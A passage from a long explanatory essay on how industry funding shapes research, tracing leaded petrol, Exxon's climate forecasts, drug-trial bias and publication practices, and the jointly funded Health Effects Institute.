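Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring isotopes to date the Earth when he noticed far more lead in his samples than theory predicted. He filtered his laboratory's air, purified the water and reagents, and made his staff wear gowns and masks to keep outside lead from getting in. He could then measure amounts of lead that contamination had hidden from everyone else.

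To get better comparisons, he also studied mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from deep in the Pacific and cores of Greenland ice, whose layers record the lead in the atmosphere at different dates.

In a September 1965 paper, Patterson estimated that Americans had about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as they would naturally have. He put the lead in preindustrial air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, against more than 1 microgram in cities, a rise of about 2,000 times. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a review published in 2025, puts the increase at the peak of leaded petrol at between 100 and 2,600 times, a range that includes his estimate. Patterson insisted that what Kehoe called "normal" was only "typical", and kept the word "natural" for the levels before people polluted the environment.

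Patterson had shown that Kehoe's baseline was polluted, but not that typical lead levels made people ill. He thought they probably did, because he expected the body's response to a poison to increase gradually rather than begin at a threshold. Later studies supported him by finding effects on children's mental performance at lower and lower doses. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, treats no level of lead as safe.

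The journal had asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper. He called its inferences "remarkably naive" but recommended publishing it so that Patterson would display his faults.

Patterson gave a darker account of what followed in a 1992 letter to Needleman. He wrote that visitors from Ethyl tried to "buy me out through research support", and that he told them science would one day shut down their operations. Afterwards, neither the Public Health Service nor the American Petroleum Institute renewed its contract with him. The timing does not prove a connection, and Needleman, who admired Patterson, relies on his word. Still, Patterson, who overturned the industry's case, had been taking oil industry money himself, and he lost it around the time his results became a threat to the industry.

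Kehoe and Patterson both testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said that the air in Cincinnati contained less lead than before, despite the growth in traffic. He did not mention that his team had taken more of its early samples from industrial sites, which may explain the fall. Patterson pointed out that the back of the page Kehoe had quoted gave figures from another monitoring network that showed a rise in the same city. Patterson answered "Not if your purpose is to sell lead" when the chairman, Edmund Muskie, asked whether it was logical to separate natural levels of lead from typical ones.

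### Dropping the rule

Kehoe's view of lead remained influential after he lost the argument. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a study of airborne lead from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy appointed a committee without Patterson and several other scientists who had warned about lead, and made Kehoe a consultant. A DuPont scientist who had claimed for years that the lead additive was harmless got the job of drafting the section on it. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that airborne lead below 2 micrograms per cubic metre raised the amount of lead in people's blood.

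The EPA proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol that February anyway. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Hanson, the official who wrote the proposal, struggled to find scientists who would support it in public. The agency therefore rejected Kehoe's rule, interpreting the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without "irrefutable evidence of harm".

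Leaded petrol disappeared partly because of health concerns and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the exhaust-cleaning devices that American carmakers began fitting widely in the 1970s. As its use declined, the average lead level in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 about two decades later, a drop that would be hard to explain if most of that lead had come from natural sources.

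### Exxon's forecasts

Exxon could not have dominated climate science as Kehoe dominated lead research, because universities and government agencies were already studying the climate. In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, showed the company's management committee a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. General Motors and Ford also knew of the danger by the 1970s, and the American Petroleum Institute had known since at least the 1950s.

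Exxon's scientists then began making their own forecasts. The company's planning department produced one as part of its technology forecasting. A 1982 briefing that included this forecast circulated widely among managers, with a notice restricting it to company use. Holman expects work meant for planning to be reliable, because the company itself bears the consequences of any errors.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested how good the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents dated 1977 to 2003. Twelve projections came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners. The other four came from outside research that they had passed on to colleagues.

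The researchers digitised the graphs and compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication to 2019. They did this in two ways. One was simply to compare the warming per decade. But a forecaster can understand the climate and still guess wrongly how much carbon dioxide people will emit. So they also divided each temperature change by the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. Multiplying the result by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives the warming that the projection implies for a doubling:

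implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between it and the observations included zero. Some graphs contained several projections for different emissions, so they also did a separate count that included each graph or table only once.

| What Supran and colleagues counted | Accurate on warming per decade | Accurate after adjusting for forcing |
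|---|---|---|
| 16 separate projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| 12 graphs and tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

The Exxon projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and eighteen academic and government projections from the same era averaged 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 per cent is perfect and a negative score means the projection did worse than assuming no warming. Exxon's own models averaged 72 to 75 per cent, depending on the method, and the independent ones averaged 69 per cent. The earliest projection, which Black took from outside research, did badly because it predicted too much warming.

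These results are slightly weaker evidence than 16 separate tests would be, because seven of the projections came from a single 1985 model and projections with wide error bars pass the accuracy test more easily. The study's own funding also raises a question, since Supran and colleagues had grants from the Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard. Two of the three had also given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies, which they disclosed. But the company documents and temperature records are public, so a sceptic can repeat the calculation.

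### What the executives said

In 1988 an internal Exxon memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Exxon's own scientists did not emphasise uncertainty in this way in their reports. Their projections had an average uncertainty of plus or minus 21 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for independent researchers. They never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

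Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference in temperature would be 1.3°C.

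In 2004 the company also claimed that scientific uncertainty still limited objective judgments about the human role in recent climate change. Between 1979 and 1985 its scientists had repeatedly estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, and their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the science, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

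ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, rejects the accusation. Its spokesman responded to the 2023 study by saying that people who talk about how "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. Exxon's scientists did not hide their work from other scientists, which is a partial defence of the company. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers, and the best-scoring projection appeared in a volume that the US Department of Energy published in 1985. Critics also sometimes hold Exxon responsible for Mobil's older advertisements, which ran when the two companies were separate.

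Neither point excuses Raymond or Tillerson. They spoke for the merged company, and they went further than saying that early models were too crude to justify costly policies. Raymond told a television interviewer in 2005 that the science could not yet determine whether people were causing the warming. Other scientists could see that he was wrong because his company had published its research, but few members of the public read climate journals, so publication did little to correct what they heard from him. Kehoe's critics had a harder task because the published research on lead was itself wrong.

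### The lawsuits

Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies over climate change, and many of the suits allege deception. The case furthest along at the US Supreme Court is one that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, filed in 2018 against ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor. The justices heard arguments on 5 October 2026, and their ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead, according to Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*.

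The companies argue that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act stop state courts from hearing claims about global emissions, an argument that has little to do with what Exxon knew. The Trump administration supports them. In an earlier brief, the companies warned that the suit would let juries make energy policy, as Law360 reported in *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit*. Boulder's lawyer told the court that the case was "about deception and about producers", not emissions.

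*Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that several justices doubted the constitutional argument, but that Brett Kavanaugh suggested Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" against state suits over pollution from elsewhere. Justices Clarence Thomas and Ketanji Brown Jackson both asked whether the court could hear the case yet, since the Colorado courts have not finished with it. If the Supreme Court decides it cannot, the suit returns to Colorado. Boulder's evidence of deception has not yet been tested at a trial like the one Judge Kessler held for the tobacco companies.

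## Medicines: company claims, company trials and company codes

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to pay for research on it and show the results to a regulator. Cigarettes and leaded petrol went on sale without any such test. The United States has required evidence of safety since 1938 and of effectiveness since 1962. Before those requirements, drug makers judged their own products. Medicines are a useful case because the industry has worked both with and without a regulator that could see its data.

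### When makers judged their own drugs

America's first food and drug law, passed in 1906, banned false labels but required no tests. In a 1911 case about a product sold as a cancer cure, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covered false statements about a drug's ingredients but not false promises of a cure. Congress responded by banning claims "intended to defraud", so prosecutors had to prove what a seller had believed.

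Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes how hard it was to prove that a medicine's maker intended fraud. In the mid-1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, seized Banbar, a diabetes remedy made of milk sugar and horsetail that some patients were taking instead of insulin. The maker defended himself with letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that their writers had died of diabetes. The court still found that he had not meant to defraud anyone, and Banbar stayed on the market. He may well have believed that it worked, since he would not have received complaints from customers who died.

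From 1905 the American Medical Association, a doctors' organization, ran a voluntary scheme in which it charged manufacturers a fee to examine their drugs and gave a Seal of Acceptance to those that passed. Companies could advertise only drugs with the seal in the association's journal, which gave them a reason to seek it. But the association had no money for clinical studies and did not let its examiners demand them, and the examiners relied heavily on the opinions of respected specialists. The association ended the scheme in 1955, and advertising in its journals then boomed.

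The law changed after a disaster that a cheap toxicity test would have prevented. In 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and then sent out 633 shipments. Nobody checked whether it was poisonous, although medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

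Massengill's first telegrams to druggists and doctors asked for the product back without saying that it was dangerous, and the company sent a stronger warning only when FDA insisted. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. FDA could seize the product only because it was labeled an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it had none. Watkins, the company's chemist, killed himself. The owner, Samuel Massengill, said that there had been "no error in the manufacture of the product" and that he felt no responsibility. He had not broken any law on drug safety, because there wasn't one at the time.

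Under the 1938 law that followed, a company had to send FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency did not object within 60 days. The evidence was often poor. William Goodrich, FDA's chief counsel, later called it "essentially a bunch of testimonials". A company physician would hand samples to local doctors, and one would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine".

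Better methods already existed. In 1948 British researchers who were short of streptomycin, a new antibiotic, published a trial in which they chose at random which tuberculosis patients received it. This stopped doctors from making the drug look better than it was by giving it to their healthier patients. Three years later, one expert estimated that 45 per cent of clinical trials still had no comparison group.

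In the late 1950s Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices. Drug companies defended their profits by pointing to the cost of research, including research on the many products that failed. A former medical director at the drug company Squibb agreed that failure was part of research but complained that the companies "market so many of their failures".

Kefauver's reforms made little progress until 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it because the company's safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical. The company had meanwhile given it to 1,200 American doctors, and FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) attributes the births of 17 deformed infants in the United States to the drug. In October 1962,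 Congress unanimously passed a law requiring companies to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies, and to wait for FDA's approval before selling it.

### The review of pre-1962 drugs

The 1962 law also told FDA to check whether the drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked, which meant auditing claims that a whole industry had made before it had to prove them. FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up thirty panels of specialists. In July 1966, FDA invited the manufacturers to submit their best evidence. The panels also used FDA's files, the published literature and their own experience. They rated each claim separately, using grades that included "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" and "ineffective".

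The Supreme Court summarised the results in a 1973 opinion, available on FindLaw. The panels evaluated about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs and found that 70 per cent of the claims lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 drugs, about one in nine, effective for everything their makers claimed.

These figures don't mean that 70 per cent of the drugs were useless, because a claim without good evidence may still be true, and before 1962 no law had obliged companies to collect the evidence. A drug could also fail on one claim and pass on another, and the most common fault was exaggerating what an effective drug could do. By 1984 FDA had found about 2,225 of roughly 3,400 products effective for at least one use, according to a letter to Congress reproduced in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016). The rest, about a third, had failed on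 every claim or were still waiting for a decision.

Freis (1970), in *Cardiovascular Drugs*, reported on the two panels that reviewed about 300 heart and circulation products. The panels found good or excellent evidence for digitalis drugs and for many diuretics and treatments for high blood pressure, but no well-designed trials for several other groups of drugs. Long-acting nitrates, which companies sold to prevent the chest pain of angina, show why testimonials had misled people. In one careful study, half of the patients on a placebo had fewer attacks over the first two to four months, and none of the long-acting pills did better than the placebo. A doctor who tried such a pill on eight patients would therefore probably have seen several improve.

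The leaflets that companies supplied with these drugs were biased too. Many gave only the lower end of the effective dose range, which kept side effects down but was too little to help many patients. One manufacturer claimed that its digitalis drug caused early stomach symptoms, which would warn patients before the drug poisoned their hearts. Freis found no evidence for this "dangerously reassuring" statement.

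Companies went to court to keep their products on sale. FDA responded with a rule granting hearings only to companies that could offer evidence from controlled studies. By the end of 1971 it had dealt with dozens of requests and found none that met the standard. It refused a hearing to Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, which had first defended its drug for premature labour with a list of references, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The Supreme Court upheld FDA's rule but decided that Hynson had by then submitted enough to deserve a hearing.

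More than sixty years after the law passed, the review has not finished. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on a group of hormone tablets in May 2026 and five proceedings that are still open. The drugs involved may stay on the market until FDA decides. One of the five proceedings concerns extended-release nitroglycerin, a long-acting nitrate. Freis's panel could not find a conclusive trial for that family of drugs. The 1962 law put the burden of proof on the seller, unlike Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, which made critics prove harm while sales continued. But for drugs already on the market, a slow decision still favoured the seller.

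### The funding effect

Companies now pay for many of the controlled trials that doctors use to choose treatments. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, measured the effect of this funding. It was published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

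They reported the differences as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

| What Lundh's team compared | Risk ratio (sponsored ÷ other) | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
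| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The team rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The figure for harms is so uncertain that it is compatible with a large bias or with none. The last row shows that sponsored papers were more likely to draw a conclusion that their own results did not support, which suggests that companies influence the wording of papers as well as the numbers.

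The team also looked for signs of sloppy or rigged methods, using a standard list of things that can bias a trial. Reviewers check whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether the staff enrolling them could guess the next assignment, whether too many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported only some of their results. They also check blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who is getting the drug. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding. Lundh's team concluded that the standard checks could not explain the industry bias they found.

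### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

The checks test whether a trial answered its question properly, but not whether the question, which the sponsor usually chooses, was fair.

A company can choose an easy comparison for its drug. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* examined 157 trials published in three leading medical journals from 2018 to 2020, and found that industry-funded trials were more often positive and more likely to compare the drug with a placebo or with nothing. Even a flawless trial of this kind doesn't show doctors whether the new drug is better than the one patients already take. Companies are not solely to blame, because American law has never required a new drug to be better than existing ones.

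When a trial does include a rival drug, the rival's dose affects the comparison. Too low a dose makes the rival seem weak, and too high a dose causes more side effects than normal use would. Either problem can occur in a trial with perfect randomisation and blinding.

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* looked at trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with one another or with other drugs. It found that the main factor associated with a trial's result was which company had sponsored it. This is stronger evidence of bias than the same pattern in placebo trials would be, because two rival statins can't both be better than each other. The pattern might still come partly from companies funding only the comparisons they expected to win.

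The sponsor also chooses the endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug has worked. A drug can lower cholesterol within weeks, but showing a difference in heart attacks may take years and thousands of patients. If a trial measures a dozen outcomes, one may well favour the drug by chance, so researchers are supposed to name a primary outcome before they start.

A company's last opportunity to influence the evidence comes after the trial ends. It can publish a favorable result several times and leave an unfavorable one unpublished, or publish the unfavorable one with a different outcome presented as the main one. People who read only the journals can't tell how often this happens, because they don't see the unpublished trials.

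### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) found the unpublished trials in the FDA's files. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application and say in advance how it will analyse the results. It later hands over the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians repeat the analysis. The agency therefore knows which trials failed and what each trial originally set out to measure.

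The researchers collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. All the trials were randomised, double-blind and placebo-controlled. The researchers then searched the journals for each trial and wrote to the companies about any they couldn't find.

| | Positive | Not positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 74 trials, as FDA judged them | 38 | 36 | 51% |
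| The 51 trials that journals published, as FDA judged them | 37 | 14 | 73% |
| The same 51 trials, as the articles presented them | 48 | 3 | 94% |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials, but 22 of the other 36 never appeared. This publication bias alone would have raised the share of positive trials from 51 per cent overall to 73 per cent among published trials.

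The rest of the distortion comes from the published articles, which contributed about as much as non-publication did. Eleven trials that had failed on their primary outcome appeared in journals as successes. Nine of the articles left out the failed result, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. Adding these 11 to the 37 gives 48 apparent successes among 51 published trials, or 94 per cent.

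Turner and colleagues also measured how much the drugs seemed to help. They used an effect size, which expresses the gap between drug and placebo in a unit that makes different trials comparable:

effect size = (average result on the drug − average result on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in FDA's data, so the published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. The articles exaggerated the effect of all 12 drugs, by 11 to 69 per cent. The effect in FDA's data was still clearly above zero, so doctors who relied on the journals were right that the drugs worked but overestimated how well.

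The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors, who prefer positive results, had rejected them. Rejection can hardly explain the 11 articles that changed the outcome, and the people who wrote them had the original trial plans.

The study also suggests why Lundh's team found so little wrong with sponsored trials. Each of the 74 trials could have passed most of the standard checks. Those checks cover selective reporting, but a reviewer who has only the published article may be unable to tell what the company first planned to measure.

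### Vioxx

The best-known case of a company misreading its own trial involved heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999. Vioxx was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, and in 2000 a Merck trial of about 8,000 patients showed that it caused fewer serious stomach problems than one of them, naproxen. But the patients on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and nobody could rule that out because the trial had no placebo group.

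The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients. In 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern about the omission. The researchers replied that the heart attacks had occurred after the date they had set in advance for counting heart problems. That date was earlier than the one for counting stomach problems, so the researchers measured the drug's benefit over a longer period than its danger.

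FDA had the full figures by early 2001, but the warning on the drug's label did not change until April 2002. Another Merck trial, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon, finally settled the matter. This time Merck compared the drug with a placebo, and after 18 months the patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits, without admitting fault.

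This case supports both critics and defenders of company research. Merck's own trials revealed the danger, and Merck stopped selling a very profitable drug when the second trial ruled out other explanations. But for the previous four years it had preferred the explanation that let it keep selling, and millions of people took Vioxx in that time.

### The defence of sponsored trials

Some researchers think the funding effect mostly has innocent causes. *Treatment Success in Cancer*, which compared company and public trials of cancer treatments, argues that companies spend heavily on early research and put only the most promising drugs into large trials. Drugs chosen this way should succeed more often. Companies also tend to run trials well. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* notes that many now hire contract research organisations, which specialise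 in running trials and have more experience than many universities. It also cites several earlier studies that found no statistically significant difference between trials with commercial and non-profit funding.

The high success rates look odd, though. Under a principle of medical ethics, doctors should assign patients to treatments at random only if they don't know which treatment is better. If they don't know, new treatments should do better in roughly half of trials. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study of 136 trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in which the new treatment did better in 53 per cent of trials with a non-profit sponsor and 74 per cent of those with a commercial one. Another study, of 546 registered trials of five classes of drug, found favourable outcomes in 85 per cent of industry-sponsored trials and 50 per cent of government-sponsored ones. Among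 trials with a non-profit sponsor, the outcome was favourable in 85 per cent if a company had contributed and 62 per cent if none had.

None of these comparisons can separate skill in choosing drugs from bias, because companies and governments test different drugs for different reasons. The antidepressant trials come closer. If companies were simply good at choosing winners, the success rate in FDA's files should be high too. It was 51 per cent there and 94 per cent in the journals, so for this class, at least, most of the apparent success came after the trials had ended. Antidepressants may be a poor guide to other drugs, since many depressed patients improve on placebo and even a useful drug will often fail a trial.

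The stronger part of the defence is that the system produces medicines that work. A company that must convince FDA's statisticians has a good reason to abandon a useless drug before paying for large trials. This fits Holman's argument that companies want accurate research when errors would cost them money. But once a drug is approved, the company gains nothing from learning that it is slightly worse than a rival's, and may lose a great deal from learning that it is dangerous.

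### What registration and raw data changed

The FDA had the raw data and knew the true results of the antidepressant trials, but this did not by itself help doctors, because the journals they read did not carry those results. Turner's team had to get the reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act. A company could still exaggerate the benefits of an approved drug, even though the agency's checks could keep a useless one off the market.

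Public registration was supposed to close that gap. If a company has to list a trial before it starts, outsiders can notice when the results fail to appear. The US government opened a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 leading medical editors announced that they would publish only trials whose sponsors had registered them in advance, and registrations rose by 73 per cent over five months the following year. The editors could withhold something companies wanted, as the American Medical Association had done when it reserved its advertising pages for drugs with its seal. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results.

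Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier study with four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The 30 trials included 13,747 patients. The FDA again judged half of the trials positive, and journals published all 15 accurately. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 trials that were not positive (47 per cent), compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the effect size fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05, and the researchers found no bias for the two newest drugs.

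The improvement was uneven. FDA approved vilazodone in 2011 with two positive trials and five negative ones in its files. Journals published both positive trials and none of the negative ones. For another drug, desvenlafaxine, the sponsor combined two failed trials in a single article and changed how it counted patients who dropped out, which turned two negative results into a positive one.

Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but they note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had the same effect without them. Four drugs are also a small sample. Better evidence on the type of antidepressant studied will be hard to get, because the FDA had approved no more of them since 2013.

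Governments have been slow to enforce the rules. By 2022, American sponsors had run up more than $5 billion in potential fines for failing to report results on time, which the government had not collected. Many journals that officially require registration were still publishing trials that had been registered late or not at all. The rules have continued to spread, however. Since the end of January 2025, every drug trial under way in the European Union has had to be on a single public system, and British regulations that took effect in April 2026 require sponsors to register trials and publish a summary of the results within a year of finishing. ClinicalTrials.gov now lists more than half a million studies.

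Registration deals with hidden trials and switched outcomes, but a company can still openly register a trial with a weak comparator or an unhelpful endpoint. One reform that might help with these flaws is the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

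### The British marketing code

In Britain, the drug industry itself does much of the work of regulating what sales representatives tell doctors, which rules on trials do not cover. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a trade association, has had a code on promoting medicines since 1958. In 1993 it set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority to handle complaints at arm's length from the association. The government's medicines regulator keeps its legal powers over advertising in reserve.

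Anyone can complain to the authority, including a rival company or an anonymous employee. The accused company replies in writing, and a panel of the authority's staff decides the case. Either side can appeal to a board chaired by an independent lawyer. A company that loses must promise to stop what it was doing and pay an administrative charge, and the authority publishes a report of the case. For serious breaches, the appeal board can order an audit of the company or reprimand it publicly. It can also refer the company to the trade association, which can suspend or expel it.

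The published reports have allowed outsiders to study the scheme, which few industry codes permit. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden 2004–2012*, counted 536 British cases in which the authority found a breach, or more than one a week for nine years. Companies paid charges of about 0.005 per cent of their sales revenue, so any deterrent must come from the publicity.

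A steady flow of breaches could mean that the authority is vigilant or that companies do not fear it. In *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-Label Promotion and Self-Regulation*, Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari (2016) examined a decade of rulings on drugs that companies had promoted for unapproved uses, and took the second view. Because the authority depends largely on complaints, it can miss private dealings between sales representatives and doctors. The researchers recommended better protection for whistleblowers, government investigations and heavier penalties.

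The authority's heaviest sanctions are rare. One came in March 2023, when the trade association suspended Novo Nordisk, a Danish company, from membership for two years. The company had paid for weight-management courses for British health professionals that promoted its own injection, Saxenda, and had not made its role clear enough. The suspension embarrassed Novo Nordisk but did not stop it from selling medicines. In September 2023 it launched a newer weight-loss injection, Wegovy, in Britain, while demand for the drug exceeded what it could make.

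## Air pollution: the Health Effects Institute and jointly funded research

Public registers make it harder for drug companies to hide a trial, but the companies still choose what to study and who does the work. In 1980 American carmakers gave up much of that control over research on exhaust fumes when they and the EPA set up the Health Effects Institute, a Boston non-profit that they fund jointly but do not run. It is the best-known attempt to use industry money to produce findings that the industry's critics will also trust.

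The carmakers would have had to pay for research anyway, because in 1977 Congress required them to test whether their vehicles' emissions harmed people's health. The Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* describes the result as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. Over the next two years the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to look for a better way.

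### The design

The EPA normally provides half of the institute's core funding, and vehicle and engine makers (28 of them in 2000) provide the other half. Because the money is pooled, a scientist who finds that diesel fumes are dangerous doesn't have to ask a carmaker for the next grant. Depending on a company for future grants may be one cause of the funding effect seen in drug trials.

An independent board of directors governs the institute, so neither funder can dismiss its staff or redirect a study. The board's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired during the Watergate scandal. The tobacco companies, by contrast, had picked the original scientific board of their research council.

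According to the EPA's description on HigherGov, a database of government awards, the institute first writes a five-year plan after consulting the EPA, the carmakers and others. Its research committee then invites proposals, outside experts evaluate them, the committee picks the winners, and the board checks the whole selection before approving it. This process would make it hard for a company to favour scientists whose methods happen to suit it, which is the danger that Holman and Bruner modelled. But the sponsors can still influence which topics the institute studies, because they have a say in the plan.

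A separate committee reviews each finished study, because the people who chose a project might judge it too leniently. The reviewers also write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which the institute publishes with the results. If the scientists claim more than their data support, the reviewers will probably correct them in the commentary.

The institute publishes a report on every study it funds, which prevents publication bias. It does not recommend policies. If it campaigned for stricter or looser limits on pollution, it would have a reason to prefer some results to others, and would probably lose one of its funders.

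The institute has published findings that carmakers probably did not want. In 2010 it reported strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse. A newer study, led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies (Health Effects Institute, 2025). The institute has also published corrections that were awkward for the other side. In 2002 researchers found a problem in the statistical model behind most studies of how daily changes in pollution affect deaths and illness. The institute published new analyses in *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003).

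### Why industry wanted the data

The institute's hardest test involved two studies of fine particles, which come largely from burning fuel. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs.

The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed adults in six places in the eastern and midwestern United States for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, it found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. A much larger study, published in 1995, used data that the American Cancer Society had collected for other purposes and found a difference of 17 per cent.

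In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set its first limits on fine particles. Companies, particularly oil companies, saw the limits as a financial threat and demanded more details of the Six Cities research, according to the Harvard Gazette (1999). Harvard refused because the data included confidential medical information about some 8,000 volunteers. When Douglas Dockery, who led the study, went to Washington to explain this to Congress, he met protesters in white lab coats with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* identifies them as employees of Citizens for a Sound Economy, an industry-backed group.

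The companies had an interest in casting doubt on the studies, but they also had reasonable arguments. Taxpayers had helped pay for the Six Cities research, and an expensive regulation now depended on it. Some scientists doubted that the researchers had fully accounted for smoking and lack of exercise. Others pointed out that a few years of pollution measurements might not represent what people had breathed over decades.

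### The reanalysis

In April 1997, Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent check of the Six Cities Study, and the American Cancer Society later offered its data too. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes in unusual detail how the institute tried to make the result acceptable to everyone.

The board appointed nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on either study but allowed critics, and one of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar, had published doubts about the findings. A separate advisory board included employees of General Motors and Mobil as well as the American Lung Association and the car workers' union. Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The experts considered each leading team's ties to Harvard and to either side of the policy dispute, and chose a Canadian group led by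 Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Krewski's team had full access to the data but had to keep them in a secure computing facility and return or dispose of every copy afterwards.

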